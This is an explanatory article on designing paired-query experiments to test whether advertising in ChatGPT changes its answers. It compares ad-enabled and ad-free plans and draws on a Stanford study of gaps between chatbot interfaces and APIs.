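# Testing whether advertising changes chatbot answers by putting the same questions to ad-enabled, ad-free and paid plans

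## The promise that ads do not influence answers, and how an outsider can test it

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has shown ads under some of its answers since February 2026. More than 1.2 billion people use it each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and they use it to compare products, among other things. OpenAI says the ads do not affect the answers. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that "advertisers have no ability to shape, rank, or alter ChatGPT's responses".

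An outsider can check only part of this statement. People outside OpenAI cannot inspect its computers to see whether two pieces of software are separate, or its tools and contracts to see whether advertisers have some way to affect the text. But anyone with an account can collect the chatbot's answers and use them to test, in part, whether ads influence them.

The promise that ads do not influence answers is broader than the one Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in a post on X. Complex's *OpenAI Plans ChatGPT Ads, Premium Users Won't Be Affected* quotes the post: "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". A company could keep Altman's promise and still break the broader one. For example, it could tune its free service to talk more about products because those conversations attract more ads. Advertising would then have changed the answers, even though no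 advertiser had paid for the change. The broader promise is the one worth testing because it also rules out this kind of influence.

OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, as Goldman (2026) reported at the time in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. The test began in the United States on 9 February and then spread to eight more countries. Scanlon (2026), in *OpenAI's ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*, gave 24 August as the starting date for 31 European markets. By 21 October, OpenAI reported 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. Only the Free plan and the cheap Go plan carry ads, so outsiders can compare them with the more expensive plans at the same time. Otherwise, they would have to compare ChatGPT's answers with its earlier answers.

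### How an ad gets under an answer

Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks for recipe ideas and might see an ad for a grocery delivery service below the reply. The ad consists of the advertiser's name and small logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link to the advertiser's page. It is labelled and visually separate from the reply. The question is whether advertising also influences the unlabelled reply above it.

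OpenAI has since added other formats. Its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and its *Reimagining advertising with AI* described tests of "Sponsored Agents", business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad. A sponsored agent presumably favours its sponsor, but the promise covers only ChatGPT's own answers, so a tester should exclude these conversations from the data.

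OpenAI has also changed how it chooses ads, or at least now describes the method more fully. Its launch announcement, *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026, Romanian edition), said that the ad most relevant to the chat would be shown first. Its current guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Each advertiser sets a maximum bid, for instance per thousand views or per click, and OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 per click. The system weighs bids against how well each ad suits the conversation.

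The guide contains no formula, but the textbook version of such an auction multiplies each bid by a relevance score, gives the slot to the advertiser with the highest result, and charges the winner the lowest price at which it would still have won. If one shoe shop bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8 and another bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, the results are 2.4 and 2.0. The shop with the lower bid wins and pays 2.0 divided by 0.8, or $2.50 a click.

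An ad's relevance depends mainly on the topic and apparent intent of the conversation. The system compares these with the ad's text, its landing page and "context hints", in which the advertiser describes the conversations where its product would fit. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists general location and device type as the other signals for users without personalised ads. Personalised ads also use past chats and earlier reactions to ads.

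EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the sequence in more detail. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find possible ads. A language model then interprets the chat and nominates candidates. Filters check the candidates for eligibility and relevance, apply policy rules and manage advertisers' budgets. An auction tool, not the language model, sets the placement and price. The system can still drop an ad at the end if it is inappropriate or arrives too late, and another model writes a neutral introduction for each remaining ad. Language models therefore take part in advertising on ChatGPT, but by this account none of them is the model that writes the answer.

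Advertisers cannot make an ad appear under a particular question, because the hints are not exact-match keywords and guarantee nothing. Testers cannot do so either, so it helps to distinguish *ad-enabled* from *ad served*. An account is *ad-enabled* if ads can appear in it and *ad-free* if they cannot. *Ad served* means that an ad actually appeared with a given answer, which happens with only some of the answers in an ad-enabled account.

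The answer can also influence which ad appears. When a user has personalised ads switched on, OpenAI lists the model's own replies in the current thread among the signals used to choose ads. If ChatGPT recommends a brand and an ad for that brand appears underneath, the recommendation may have triggered the ad. This looks like paid advice, but it would happen regularly even if OpenAI fully kept its promise.

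### Three routes by which advertising could still reach the text

A test needs a definition of influence, and Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, supply a usable one. They define commercial influence as the difference between what a system produces under some commercial intervention and what it would have produced without any. For the probability that the system recommends product x to a user with preferences u in context c, they write:

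P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here π is the intervention, and do(∅) means no intervention. The definition doesn't specify where in the system the intervention happens, and for ChatGPT there are three places to look for it.

An ad could influence an individual answer if the system matched it to the conversation and some information about it reached the chat model as the model wrote the reply. The brand's name might appear in a hidden instruction, for example, or the advertiser's page among the sources. This is probably what most people worry about, and it is the route that OpenAI's description most directly excludes. By default, ChatGPT cannot see the ads on a user's screen, although the user can share one through a menu option called "Ask ChatGPT", which testers should avoid. EconoTimes adds that a delay or outage on the advertising side does not hold up the answer. This supports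 OpenAI's promise, since an answer that never waits for an ad cannot require one. The support is limited, however, because a model could still use an ad that arrived in time, and because the whole description comes from the company whose promise is in question.

Advertising could instead influence answers through the type of account. OpenAI could give ad-enabled accounts a different model, or different standing instructions (text placed ahead of every conversation, which the user does not see), and these could favour advertisers or just encourage talk about shopping. No ad would need to appear with the answer. Running ads on separate servers would not prevent this, because OpenAI would only have to set up the chat model differently for each type of account. OpenAI denies doing anything like this, and specifically denies that switching a Free account to its ad-free option changes how ChatGPT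 answers. A tester who finds a difference between accounts still cannot assume that ads caused it, because plans also differ in models and tools for reasons unrelated to ads.

Finally, influence could reach the whole service, through training or through search sources that every plan shares.

Comparing ad-enabled and ad-free accounts can reveal advertising's influence on a single answer or on an account, because the two accounts may then receive different answers. The comparison may miss influence on the whole service, because paying subscribers would receive the same biased answers as everyone else.

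Comparing accounts is a better test than counting how often advertisers turn up in answers, because advertisers may be prominent for many other reasons. They may be larger firms with more reviews. They may also adapt their own web pages so that chatbots pick them up, which Qiu and Mei class as steering by third parties and which needs no help from the platform. Both would tend to make a brand more prominent in ad-free accounts as well as ad-enabled ones, so comparing the accounts removes much of their effect, which a simple count would leave in.

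### One question, two accounts

Qiu and Mei's formula requires the same conversation both with and without advertising in the system, but nobody can observe both. The nearest substitute is a *paired query*, in which the tester sends the same question to two versions of the service at nearly the same time and compares the answers question by question. Each version is called an *arm* of the test.

In an invented example, a tester opens two new accounts, one ad-enabled and one ad-free, and at noon asks both, "What are good running shoes for a beginner on a budget?" The ad-enabled account recommends four brands, including one called Alderway, and an Alderway ad appears below the answer. The ad-free account also recommends four brands, but not Alderway. The tester posts screenshots of the two answers side by side online.

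Different answers from an ad-enabled account and an ad-free one don't prove that ads changed the answer. The main reason is *nondeterminism*, which means that the same system can answer the same question differently each time. A chatbot generates its reply in small pieces and usually picks each piece at random from several likely candidates. If it searches the web first, it may also find different pages each time. The tester might have seen the same difference between two ad-free accounts, or by asking one account twice.

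The tester also needs the *mention rate*, the share of answers that name or recommend a given brand. Suppose ads have no influence and Alderway's mention rate is 60% in both arms. There is still a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that a pair will look suspicious because Alderway appears in the ad-enabled answer and not in the ad-free one. Somebody who tried ten such questions, each with the same odds, would have a 94% chance of finding at least one suspicious pair to post.

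Now suppose that ads do influence answers and raise the mention rate in the ad-enabled arm to 70%. Out of 100 pairs, the tester should see the following results on average.

| Which answers name Alderway | No influence (60% and 60%) | Influence (70% and 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 36 | 42 |
| Neither | 16 | 12 |
| Only the ad-enabled answer | 24 | 28 |
| Only the ad-free answer | 24 | 18 |

A pair of matching screenshots is no more informative than a pair that differs. The two answers match on whether they mention Alderway in 52 pairs out of 100 without influence and in 54 with it. Influence changes how the remaining pairs split, from 24 against 24 to 28 against 18. The gap of ten is the difference between the mention rates of 70% and 60%, and a tester can see it only by counting many pairs.

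Sending the same question to both arms at the same time protects the comparison from anything that changes over the weeks, such as a new model, a shoe going out of stock or a fresh batch of reviews. Using the same wording also matters because some questions produce far more brand names than others. The answers will still vary at random, and only repeating the questions can account for that.

Mention rates are easy to count, but they don't capture every kind of commercial influence. Qiu and Mei point out that it can change an answer's emphasis, its sources and the options it compares without changing which products it names. For example, two answers might both include Alderway, but one might call it a sensible first shoe while the other warns that it wears out quickly. A tester can also record the order of recommendations, the sources and the tone, though scoring these takes more judgement.

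Counting every answer in the ad-enabled arm is fairer than counting only those that came with an ad. Ads are chosen to suit the conversation, so an answer full of running-shoe brands may be more likely to attract a running-shoe ad. The answers with ads would then name Alderway more often even if the ads did nothing. Including the answers without ads dilutes any effect that depends on an ad being present. If ads accompanied one answer in five and raised Alderway's mention rate by ten percentage points on those answers alone, the two arms would differ by two points.

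## ChatGPT's plans as the arms of an experiment

In the running-shoe example, the two accounts differed only in whether they could show ads. ChatGPT's real plans also differ in other ways, so a tester who compares the wrong pair may be unable to isolate the effect of advertising, even with thousands of answers. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of answers from ad-enabled and ad-free versions of ChatGPT, so there is no precedent for which plans to compare.

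Free and Go both show ads, but only Free users can turn them off, using a setting called Ads-Free that lowers their usage limits. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Introduces Lower-Priced Subscription Tier, Ads Coming Soon* (2026) listed monthly US prices in January of $8 for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro, the last two being ad-free. Pro now also comes in $100 and $500 versions. People can also use ChatGPT without logging in, or open a Temporary Chat, which does not appear in the account's history.

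The table compares these versions as they were in early December 2026. It draws mainly on OpenAI's help pages *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* and *What is ChatGPT Go?*. "Unclear" means that OpenAI does not say.

| Version | Ads | Default model | Reasoning | Web search | Memory | Text messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, ads on | Yes | GPT-5.6 Luna | "Think" button, also Luna | Yes | Limited | Unlimited |
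| Free, Ads-Free | No | Presumably Luna | Unclear | Unclear; deep research may go | Unclear | Fewer; number unpublished |
| Go | Yes | GPT-5.6 Luna | "Think" button, also Luna | Yes | Longer than Free | Unlimited |
| Plus | No | GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol | Medium and High | Yes | Longer than Go | Caps on reasoning |
| Pro | No | GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol | Up to Extra High and Pro | Yes | Longest | Higher caps; separate ones for Pro models |
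| Logged out | Yes | Apparently Luna | Unclear | Unclear | No account memory | Unclear |
| Temporary Chat | No | Presumably that of the plan | Presumably that of the plan | Unclear | Off by default | Presumably those of the plan |

Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, and Sol is a more capable one for complex work. Reasoning ("thinking" in ChatGPT's menus) means the model works through a question before it answers.

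OpenAI's pages conflict on which model the Free and Go plans use. According to the 7 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, both plans would get GPT-6 Luna the following day. The three help pages, all updated more recently, still list GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI may have delayed the change, or it may not have corrected the help pages. The page about Go does contain outdated material, since it still says OpenAI "may start testing" ads on that plan, months after the tests began. A tester should therefore record what each account displays on the day of the test, including any model name, and use the help pages only for planning.

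### Free against Plus

Comparing Free with Plus is the obvious test. Plus is the cheapest paid plan without ads, many people already have it, and two friends on different plans could start this afternoon. But going from Free to Plus changes the model as well as the ads, and it changes memory and other features too. If these influences simply add up, the gap in a brand's mention rate is:

Free − Plus = effect of ads + effect of the model + effect of the plan's other features

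Suppose ads have no effect, but the model on Free recommends Alderway, the invented shoe brand, in 60% of its answers, while the model on Plus tends to find a critical review and recommends it in only 48%. A tester could mistake that 12-point gap for an effect of advertising. The tester could also miss a real effect. If ads raised Alderway's mention rate on Free by 12 points and the smaller model lowered it by 12, there would be no gap to see. Asking more questions would not correct either mistake, because the tester would only be measuring the combined effect of ads and model more precisely.

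There is good reason to expect the models to recommend different products. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported on 24 November that OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol with better web research and instruction following. A model that searches better may find different shops and reviews. GPT-6 can also build visual elements into its answers, such as side-by-side comparisons, which may hold more brand names than a paragraph would. Users on the Plus plan can choose simpler answers in the settings, but some visual elements may remain.

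The tester cannot solve the problem by giving both accounts the same model, because Plus users can select GPT-5.6 Sol for an ordinary chat but not GPT-5.6 Luna. They can select Luna in Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, and in Codex, its programming tool. Developers can also use Luna through the API, which connects their own programs to the model. Using any of these would match the models, but the tester would then be comparing different products.

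Comparing Free with Plus was a better test earlier in the year. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, every plan had access to GPT-5.5 in June, so a tester could have compared two accounts that both used its fast version, GPT-5.5 Instant. Even then, ChatGPT switched Free users to a smaller model when they reached their limit. On 6 August OpenAI announced that Luna would become the default for Free and Go, while Plus and Pro received an updated Sol. Anyone who ran the same test in June and September might have found a larger gap between Free and Plus the second time, and the change of models alone could explain the increase.

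Until mid-September, ChatGPT could switch a Plus user from a fast answer to a reasoning one without being asked. OpenAI has since ended this on Plus and Pro, except for safety purposes, so a tester can choose a level and expect it to stay there. Usage limits could still disrupt a long test, because ChatGPT may continue with another model once a user has exhausted the reasoning allowance. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* reported that OpenAI was testing a single allowance for Chat and Work together, and was expected to extend it to Plus in December.

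The more expensive plans make worse comparisons. Pro has models and reasoning levels that Free lacks. In Business and Enterprise workspaces, administrators control which models people can use, and Business has a setting that lets ChatGPT reason for longer automatically.

### Turning ads off within the Free plan

The strongest comparison available to an outsider is between Free accounts with ads on and Free accounts with ads off. Both groups are on the same plan and, more importantly, the tester can decide at random which accounts show ads.

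To turn ads off, the user opens the ads controls in the settings, chooses to go ad-free, and accepts reduced message limits. The change is free and reversible. Turning off ad personalisation is a separate choice that affects how OpenAI chooses ads but does not remove them. The ad-free option exists only on the Free plan and may appear only in regions where OpenAI runs ads.

Random assignment matters because people who choose Ads-Free probably differ from people who don't. They may use ChatGPT less, so the lower limits bother them less. They may also dislike shopping talk and have told ChatGPT so, and its memory of those conversations could change its recommendations. A tester who recruited existing users of both kinds would measure these differences along with any effect of ads.

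The tester could open 40 new Free accounts in the same region, turn memory off, leave custom instructions empty, and randomly choose 20 to switch to Ads-Free. The accounts might still differ in ways that nobody outside OpenAI can see, but any link between those differences and the ad setting would be due to chance. This is the closest an outsider can get to the comparison in Qiu and Mei's formula.

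Each arm needs many accounts because OpenAI often introduces changes gradually, so two accounts on the same plan may not be running the same software. Suppose half of all Free accounts had moved to GPT-6 Luna, the other half still had GPT-5.6 Luna, and the two models differed by 20 points in how often they recommended Alderway. A tester with one account in each arm would have a 50% chance of drawing two different models, which would create a false gap of 20 points however many questions the accounts answered. With 20 accounts in each arm, the false gap from an uneven mix of models would typically be about 3 points.

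The tester can reduce the problem further by using every account in both arms. Half the accounts start with ads on and half with Ads-Free, and after a week they all swap. Each account is then compared with itself, so lasting differences between accounts cancel out. This works only if nothing from the first week carries over into the second, which is another reason to keep memory off. Equal numbers should swap in each direction so that a new model released in the second week affects both arms alike.

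Both arms should be in the same time zone, because ChatGPT has taken more account of the user's local time since August. Since 30 October, OpenAI has been rolling out a feature that lets one phone stay signed in to two accounts, each with its own settings and memory. One phone could therefore hold an account from each arm, though two devices may make it easier to send the two questions at nearly the same moment.

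The same design would work for any chatbot that lets users turn ads off without changing plans. Google and Microsoft also put ads in their AI search products, but neither seems to let users turn them off for free, so outsiders would have to rely on weaker comparisons.

### What else the Ads-Free setting changes

Random assignment makes the accounts comparable, but it does not separate the effect of ads from the effects of everything else the setting changes. OpenAI gives Ads-Free accounts lower limits and fewer tools. If answers differ between the two arms, the tester can conclude that the setting made a difference, but not whether the ads, the limits or the tools caused it.

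OpenAI doesn't publish the message limit for Ads-Free accounts, and TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT’s ad-free option so you don’t have to*, an account of a trial in August, called the company evasive about how many messages users give up to avoid ads. The gap between Ads-Free and ordinary Free accounts may have grown since then. OpenAI has given Free users unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, but its page about ads still lists fewer messages as a condition of Ads-Free. OpenAI doesn't say there whether the unlimited chats extend to Ads-Free accounts.

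A limit can bias the results in two ways. The simpler one is that some answers will be missing. If the Ads-Free accounts reach their limit every afternoon while the ad-enabled ones keep working, the arms will contain different questions from different times of day. The tester can prevent this by discarding the whole pair whenever one answer is missing.

The other danger is that ChatGPT may switch Ads-Free users to a smaller model when they reach their limit. Earlier in the year, it did this to Free users, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced their fallback model, GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, with GPT-5.5 Instant Mini. OpenAI does not currently describe a fallback for Ads-Free accounts. It says a user who reaches a limit may see a banner offering a paid plan or a return to ads. If an undisclosed fallback did exist, some answers in the Ads-Free arm would come from a weaker model, and the tester would have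 the same problem as with Free and Plus.

The tester should be able to avoid the limit altogether by sending questions from a spare Ads-Free account until the banner appears, then sending no more than half that number a day from each account in the real test. If the banner appeared after 20 messages, the tester could still collect 200 answers a day by sending ten questions from each of 20 accounts. The ad-enabled accounts should send the same number, even though they could send more. The tester should also avoid pressing "Show ads" on the banner, because that would move the account into the ad-enabled arm.

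The missing tools are harder to deal with. OpenAI says Ads-Free users may lose tools such as image generation and deep research, which carries out long investigations on the web. A question about running shoes needs neither. Ordinary web search matters far more because it can determine which brands the model reads about just before it answers. OpenAI does not say whether Ads-Free affects web search, but the tester can check by counting how many answers in each arm cite web pages.

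If ChatGPT searches the web less often for Ads-Free accounts, comparing only the answers that used search would lose some of the benefit of random assignment, because those answers could come from different mixtures of questions. For example, ChatGPT might search for nearly every shopping question on ad-enabled accounts, but only for difficult ones on Ads-Free accounts. It is better to report the gap between the plans for all answers, and to run a second set of questions that explicitly tell ChatGPT to search the web. If the gap disappears in the second set, the difference in searching probably caused it.

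The plans may also differ in small ways that the tester cannot see. A chat model's standing instructions usually list its tools, and an Ads-Free account with fewer tools may have a shorter list. Even a change to the instructions that is not meant to affect the answers could alter them slightly. A tester can hardly rely on OpenAI's denial that Ads-Free changes the answers, because that denial is close to the claim being tested.

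Innocent changes of this kind are unlikely to favour advertisers. A shorter list of tools might make ChatGPT name fewer shoe brands, but it is unlikely to remove only the brands that buy ads. The tester can therefore check whether advertisers gain more than similar brands that don't advertise. Without this check, a gap between the two settings is a reason to investigate further but not yet evidence of commercial influence.

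### Temporary Chat as a second way to remove ads

According to OpenAI, Temporary Chat shows no ads. By default it also uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins, so each question gets a clean start. A tester who used it in both arms to keep memory out would therefore remove the ads from the ad-enabled arm, and would probably find no difference between the arms. Ordinary new chats with memory turned off avoid this problem.

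Temporary Chat is more useful as an additional comparison. It removes ads from one conversation but leaves the account ad-enabled, whereas Ads-Free changes the account. By using both, a tester can try to separate the effect of a matched ad from the effect of the account's setup. The table gives invented mention rates for Alderway in each case.

| Account and type of chat | If the matched ad affects the answer | If the account's setup affects the answer |
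|---|---|---|
| Ads on, ordinary chat | 66% | 66% |
| Ads on, Temporary Chat | 60% | 66% |
| Ads-Free, ordinary chat | 60% | 60% |
| Ads-Free, Temporary Chat | 60% | 60% |

The tester needs the two Ads-Free rows because Temporary Chat might change answers for reasons unrelated to ads. If it lowered Alderway's mention rate by three points in an Ads-Free account, the tester should expect a similar fall in an ad-enabled account and subtract it before drawing any conclusion about ads. The method also assumes that a Temporary Chat keeps the account's setup. If OpenAI gave every Temporary Chat the same standing instructions, any effect of the account's setup would also disappear in Temporary Chat, and the tester would mistake it for an effect of the matched ad.

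The tester should record every ad to check that Temporary Chats really are ad-free. A columnist in the Standard-Examiner's *Tech Matters* told readers that an ad can still draw on the context of a temporary conversation, which contradicts OpenAI's rule. OpenAI is the better source for its own policy, and the columnist may have been wrong.

Since 27 August, users have also been able to personalise a Temporary Chat with their memories and custom instructions. They choose this at the start and cannot change it later. A tester should leave personalisation off and record that it was off, because two Temporary Chats may now draw on different information.

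### What Go and Plus can add

Go is a paid plan with ads, so it helps separate the effect of paying from the effect of being ad-free. Free and Go both carry ads, use Luna, and have unlimited everyday text chats. Go offers a longer memory, a larger context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) and more use of tools such as file uploads. These differences shouldn't matter much for a one-line question in a new chat with memory off. If the two plans still give clearly different recommendations, then something about the plans affects answers in a way that OpenAI's descriptions don't suggest.

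A gap between Free and Go would not show that ads had influenced either plan. OpenAI might show Go users fewer or different ads, or might have tuned the two plans differently for reasons unrelated to advertising. Finding no gap would be more useful, since it would suggest that paying for a small subscription does not in itself change what ChatGPT recommends.

Comparing Go with Plus compares paying users who see ads with paying users who don't. This removes payment as an explanation, but the model also changes, from Luna on Go to Sol on Plus, so the comparison has the same main weakness as Free against Plus. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* also said Plus had higher memory and context limits than Go, though those differences should matter less for short questions in new chats.

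Plus becomes more informative when the tester also has an Ads-Free arm. Neither shows ads, so a gap between Ads-Free and Plus gives some idea of how much answers differ between plans when ads are absent from both. Suppose Alderway appears in 66% of answers on Free with ads, 60% on Free with Ads-Free and 48% on Plus. The gap of 18 points between Free and Plus then divides as follows:

66 − 48 = (66 − 60) + (60 − 48) = 6 + 12

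Two thirds of the apparent effect is a difference between two ad-free arms. Only the remaining 6 points could be due to the ads or to something else about the Ads-Free setting. A comparison of only Free and Plus would have shown an effect three times as large.

At the January prices, 20 Go accounts would cost $160 a month and 20 Plus accounts $400, while both Free arms cost nothing. A tester with a small budget would do better to add more Free accounts than to pay for Plus. A tester already running a large test on the Free plan could reasonably add a few Go and Plus accounts, mainly to see whether differences between plans are large enough to make other people's comparisons misleading.

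### Logged-out sessions, a control that stopped being one

In February 2026, using ChatGPT without logging in would have seemed a convenient ad-free arm, since it cost nothing and carried no account memory. OpenAI had said that its ad test was for logged-in adults, and VPNCentral's *OpenAI’s public pages still show ChatGPT ads as a U.S. test* described a help page where OpenAI ruled out ads for logged-out users.

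AdExchanger's *ChatGPT ads have begun showing up for logged out users* reported in April that OpenAI appeared to have begun showing ads to logged-out users without an official announcement. A spokesperson had said in February that these users would be part of the next round of testing, but had given no date. When AdExchanger published its report, OpenAI still stated on its website that logged-out users would not see ads, while also describing the logged-out ad experience there as suitable for all ages.

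Logged-out sessions can currently show ads. OpenAI says that these ads are suitable for all audiences, and that it shows ads with mature content only to eligible logged-in users. A logged-out session is therefore an ad-enabled arm, with a somewhat different selection of ads from a Free account.

A tester who missed the change could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was keeping its promise. Suppose ads raised Alderway's mention rate by ten points wherever they were enabled, and the tester used logged-out sessions as the control. Before the change, the gap between the arms would have been ten points. If the change came halfway through the test, the average gap would have been five points. In a test that began after the change, there would have been no gap, because ads would have influenced both arms equally.

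Reading the help page every week would not have prevented this, because the page was out of date. Recording ads in the control arm would have worked better. If ads appear with 5% of answers, the chance of seeing none in 59 answers is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%, so about 60 answers without an ad are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. The check needs repeating throughout the test, and it can only detect ads that appear on the screen.

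The help page that VPNCentral described also ruled out ads in Temporary Chats, after image generation and in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Image generation now has its own ad format, and OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working in August. Of the four exclusions, only Temporary Chat still provides a usable ad-free session, and OpenAI could change that too.

### Accounts and topics that OpenAI excludes from ads

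An ad-enabled arm can also contain accounts that never show an ad, because OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It relies partly on the age the user has given and partly on a prediction from other signals, including the age of the account, the hours of use, patterns of use over time and the general topics of conversation. A week-old test account that asks about running shoes at regular intervals all night is unusual on several of these signals. OpenAI's system might classify it as a minor's account, and the tester might not know.

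If four of the 20 ad-enabled accounts showed no ads, an effect of ten points would shrink to eight. Removing those four afterwards would make the arms less comparable, because the tester could not tell which accounts in the Ads-Free arm would also have shown none. It is better to run all 40 accounts with ads on for a week, keep those that show at least one ad, and then assign them to the arms at random. Both arms will then consist of accounts that OpenAI has treated as eligible for ads.

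The choice of topics also matters, because OpenAI says that ads cannot appear near sensitive subjects, including personal health, mental health and politics. A test about painkillers or therapy apps would therefore have few or no ads in its ad-enabled arm, and could show little about whether an ad affects the answer above it. However, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported on 12 August that OpenAI was allowing some health and finance advertisers, and that its rules had changed four times since March.

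OpenAI decides separately who can advertise and which conversations can carry ads. A health company may be eligible to buy ads, but OpenAI says it will not place them next to personal health questions. A question about the best blood-pressure monitor under $50 might or might not count as one, so running shoes, suitcases and coffee machines are safer subjects for the main test.

Topics excluded from advertising could still provide a small extra check. If no ad can appear beside a question about painkillers, a matched ad should not be able to influence the answer. If a painkiller brand did better in ad-enabled accounts than in Ads-Free ones, that would suggest the difference came from how OpenAI sets up the accounts. The tester would first need to find brands in these categories that advertise in ChatGPT, and there may not be many.

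## The Stanford comparison of chatbot interfaces and APIs

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) put identical questions to nominally the same models through the interface, which is the website that ordinary users see, and through the API. Researchers often test models through the API because it is easier to automate, and the team wanted to know whether the results also hold for the website. The study was not about ads, but it is probably the most careful published example of paired queries to chatbots, and a tester of ads could copy most of the procedure.

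The team tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Anthropic's Claude and two of Google's Gemini. The questions came from nine benchmarks, or standard test sets, and covered subjects such as school science, arithmetic, common sense, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each system received every question five times through its chatbot interface and five times through its API. The work ran from 6 March to 24 May 2026 and produced about 102,000 answers.

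### Keeping the two arms alike

A program controlled the web browsers. For each question, it opened a new chat in every session, selected the model and prepared the prompt without sending it. It waited until all the sessions, including those using the API, were ready, then sent the prompts within seconds of each other. Without this wait, one slow page or failed login could have put one arm hours behind the other, and the two might have been using different versions of the service.

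Each trial used a new Chrome profile with no cookies or browsing data, so earlier sessions could not affect the answers. The team also turned off memory and opened a new chat for every question, so that a question about suitcases, for example, would not influence the answer to the next one, about shoes. According to one appendix, however, the team asked the social bias questions one after another with the earlier conversation attached. This probably made little difference, since ChatGPT scored 93.7% on those questions when each had its own conversation and 93.9% in the main run.

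The team used five ChatGPT accounts and three each for Claude and Gemini. Each company's accounts had the same plan and settings, and the team rotated the five trials among them. Rotation reduces the influence of any one account with an unusual version of the chatbot, but it doesn't show how much the accounts differ.

All the requests came from the same network, which kept the user's apparent location constant. The team also switched off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's search couldn't be switched off, so each Gemini prompt began with a request not to use it. These steps were meant to avoid comparing an answer that used search with one that relied only on the model's training. A test of ads should leave search on, because people who ask ChatGPT for shopping advice normally have it on, and an advertiser's pages might reach the answer through search.

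The team saved each web page in full, then removed formatting, citations and buttons so that the same program could score answers from both the interface and the API. This step matters even more in a test of ads. If an Alderway ad appears below an answer and the program counts every "Alderway" on the page, the ad will raise the mention rate in the ad-enabled arm only. The tester should keep the full page as a record of the ad, but remove the ad from the text before counting brands.

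None of these steps controls what happens on a company's servers. A company can send some accounts or requests to a different variant of a model without telling anyone. It can also run A/B tests, which show a change to only some users. The Stanford team also could not confirm that a model on the website was exactly the one with the same name in the API, which they treat as a central limitation of the study. Sending questions at the same moment does not remove these differences. In a test within ChatGPT's Free plan, random assignment at least makes the differences equally likely to affect either arm, unless OpenAI ties them to the ad setting.

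### Sizeable gaps without any ads

All seven systems scored higher through their APIs than on their websites, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The website answers were also less consistent. Across two tries at the same question, the API answers were either both right or both wrong in 96.9% of cases, compared with 94.8% for the website answers.

Some benchmarks showed much larger gaps, and a few went the other way. These ChatGPT results show the range.

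| Model | Benchmark | API | Interface | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | WinoGrande (working out who or what a sentence refers to) | 94.0% | 75.0% | 19.0 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | AITA (not siding with whichever party to a dispute is asking) | 84.8% | 75.6% | 9.2 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 89.0% | 80.3% | 8.7 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 98.3% | 93.3% | 5.0 |
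| GPT 5.3 Instant | HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending to a passage) | 88.3% | 91.3% | −3.0 |

The team's ChatGPT accounts were all on the Enterprise plan, which OpenAI keeps free of ads, and ChatGPT's ads do not appear in the API either. Both arms were therefore ad-free, yet they performed differently. A tester who found similar gaps between an ad-enabled account and the API might easily blame the ads. The Stanford results are a strong reason not to use the API as the ad-free arm, even though it is easy to automate.

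The 3.4-point gap doesn't predict the gap on shopping questions. Most of these benchmarks have right answers, but a question about running shoes doesn't, so the chatbot interface and the API could differ by more or less than that in how often they recommend Alderway. Wang and colleagues tested only one plan per company, so their study doesn't measure how Free differs from Plus. They note that other plans might show different gaps.

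To look for the cause of the gap, the team tested the standing instructions that the websites use and plain API questions lack. What appear to be copies of these instructions have circulated publicly for five of the seven systems. Adding them to the API questions lowered agreement between repeated tries from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' level. But the average accuracy gap for these systems, counting gaps in either direction, only moved from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness made no reliable difference, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in just one of eight comparisons.

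Standing instructions can nevertheless change answers a lot. With the circulated instructions added, GPT 5.3 Instant's API score on HellaSwag dropped from 88.3% to 63.0%, even further from the website's 91.3%. The circulated text may have been incomplete or out of date. Even so, after a drop that large, a tester can't assume that the effect would be small if ChatGPT's Ads-Free setting came with slightly different standing instructions.

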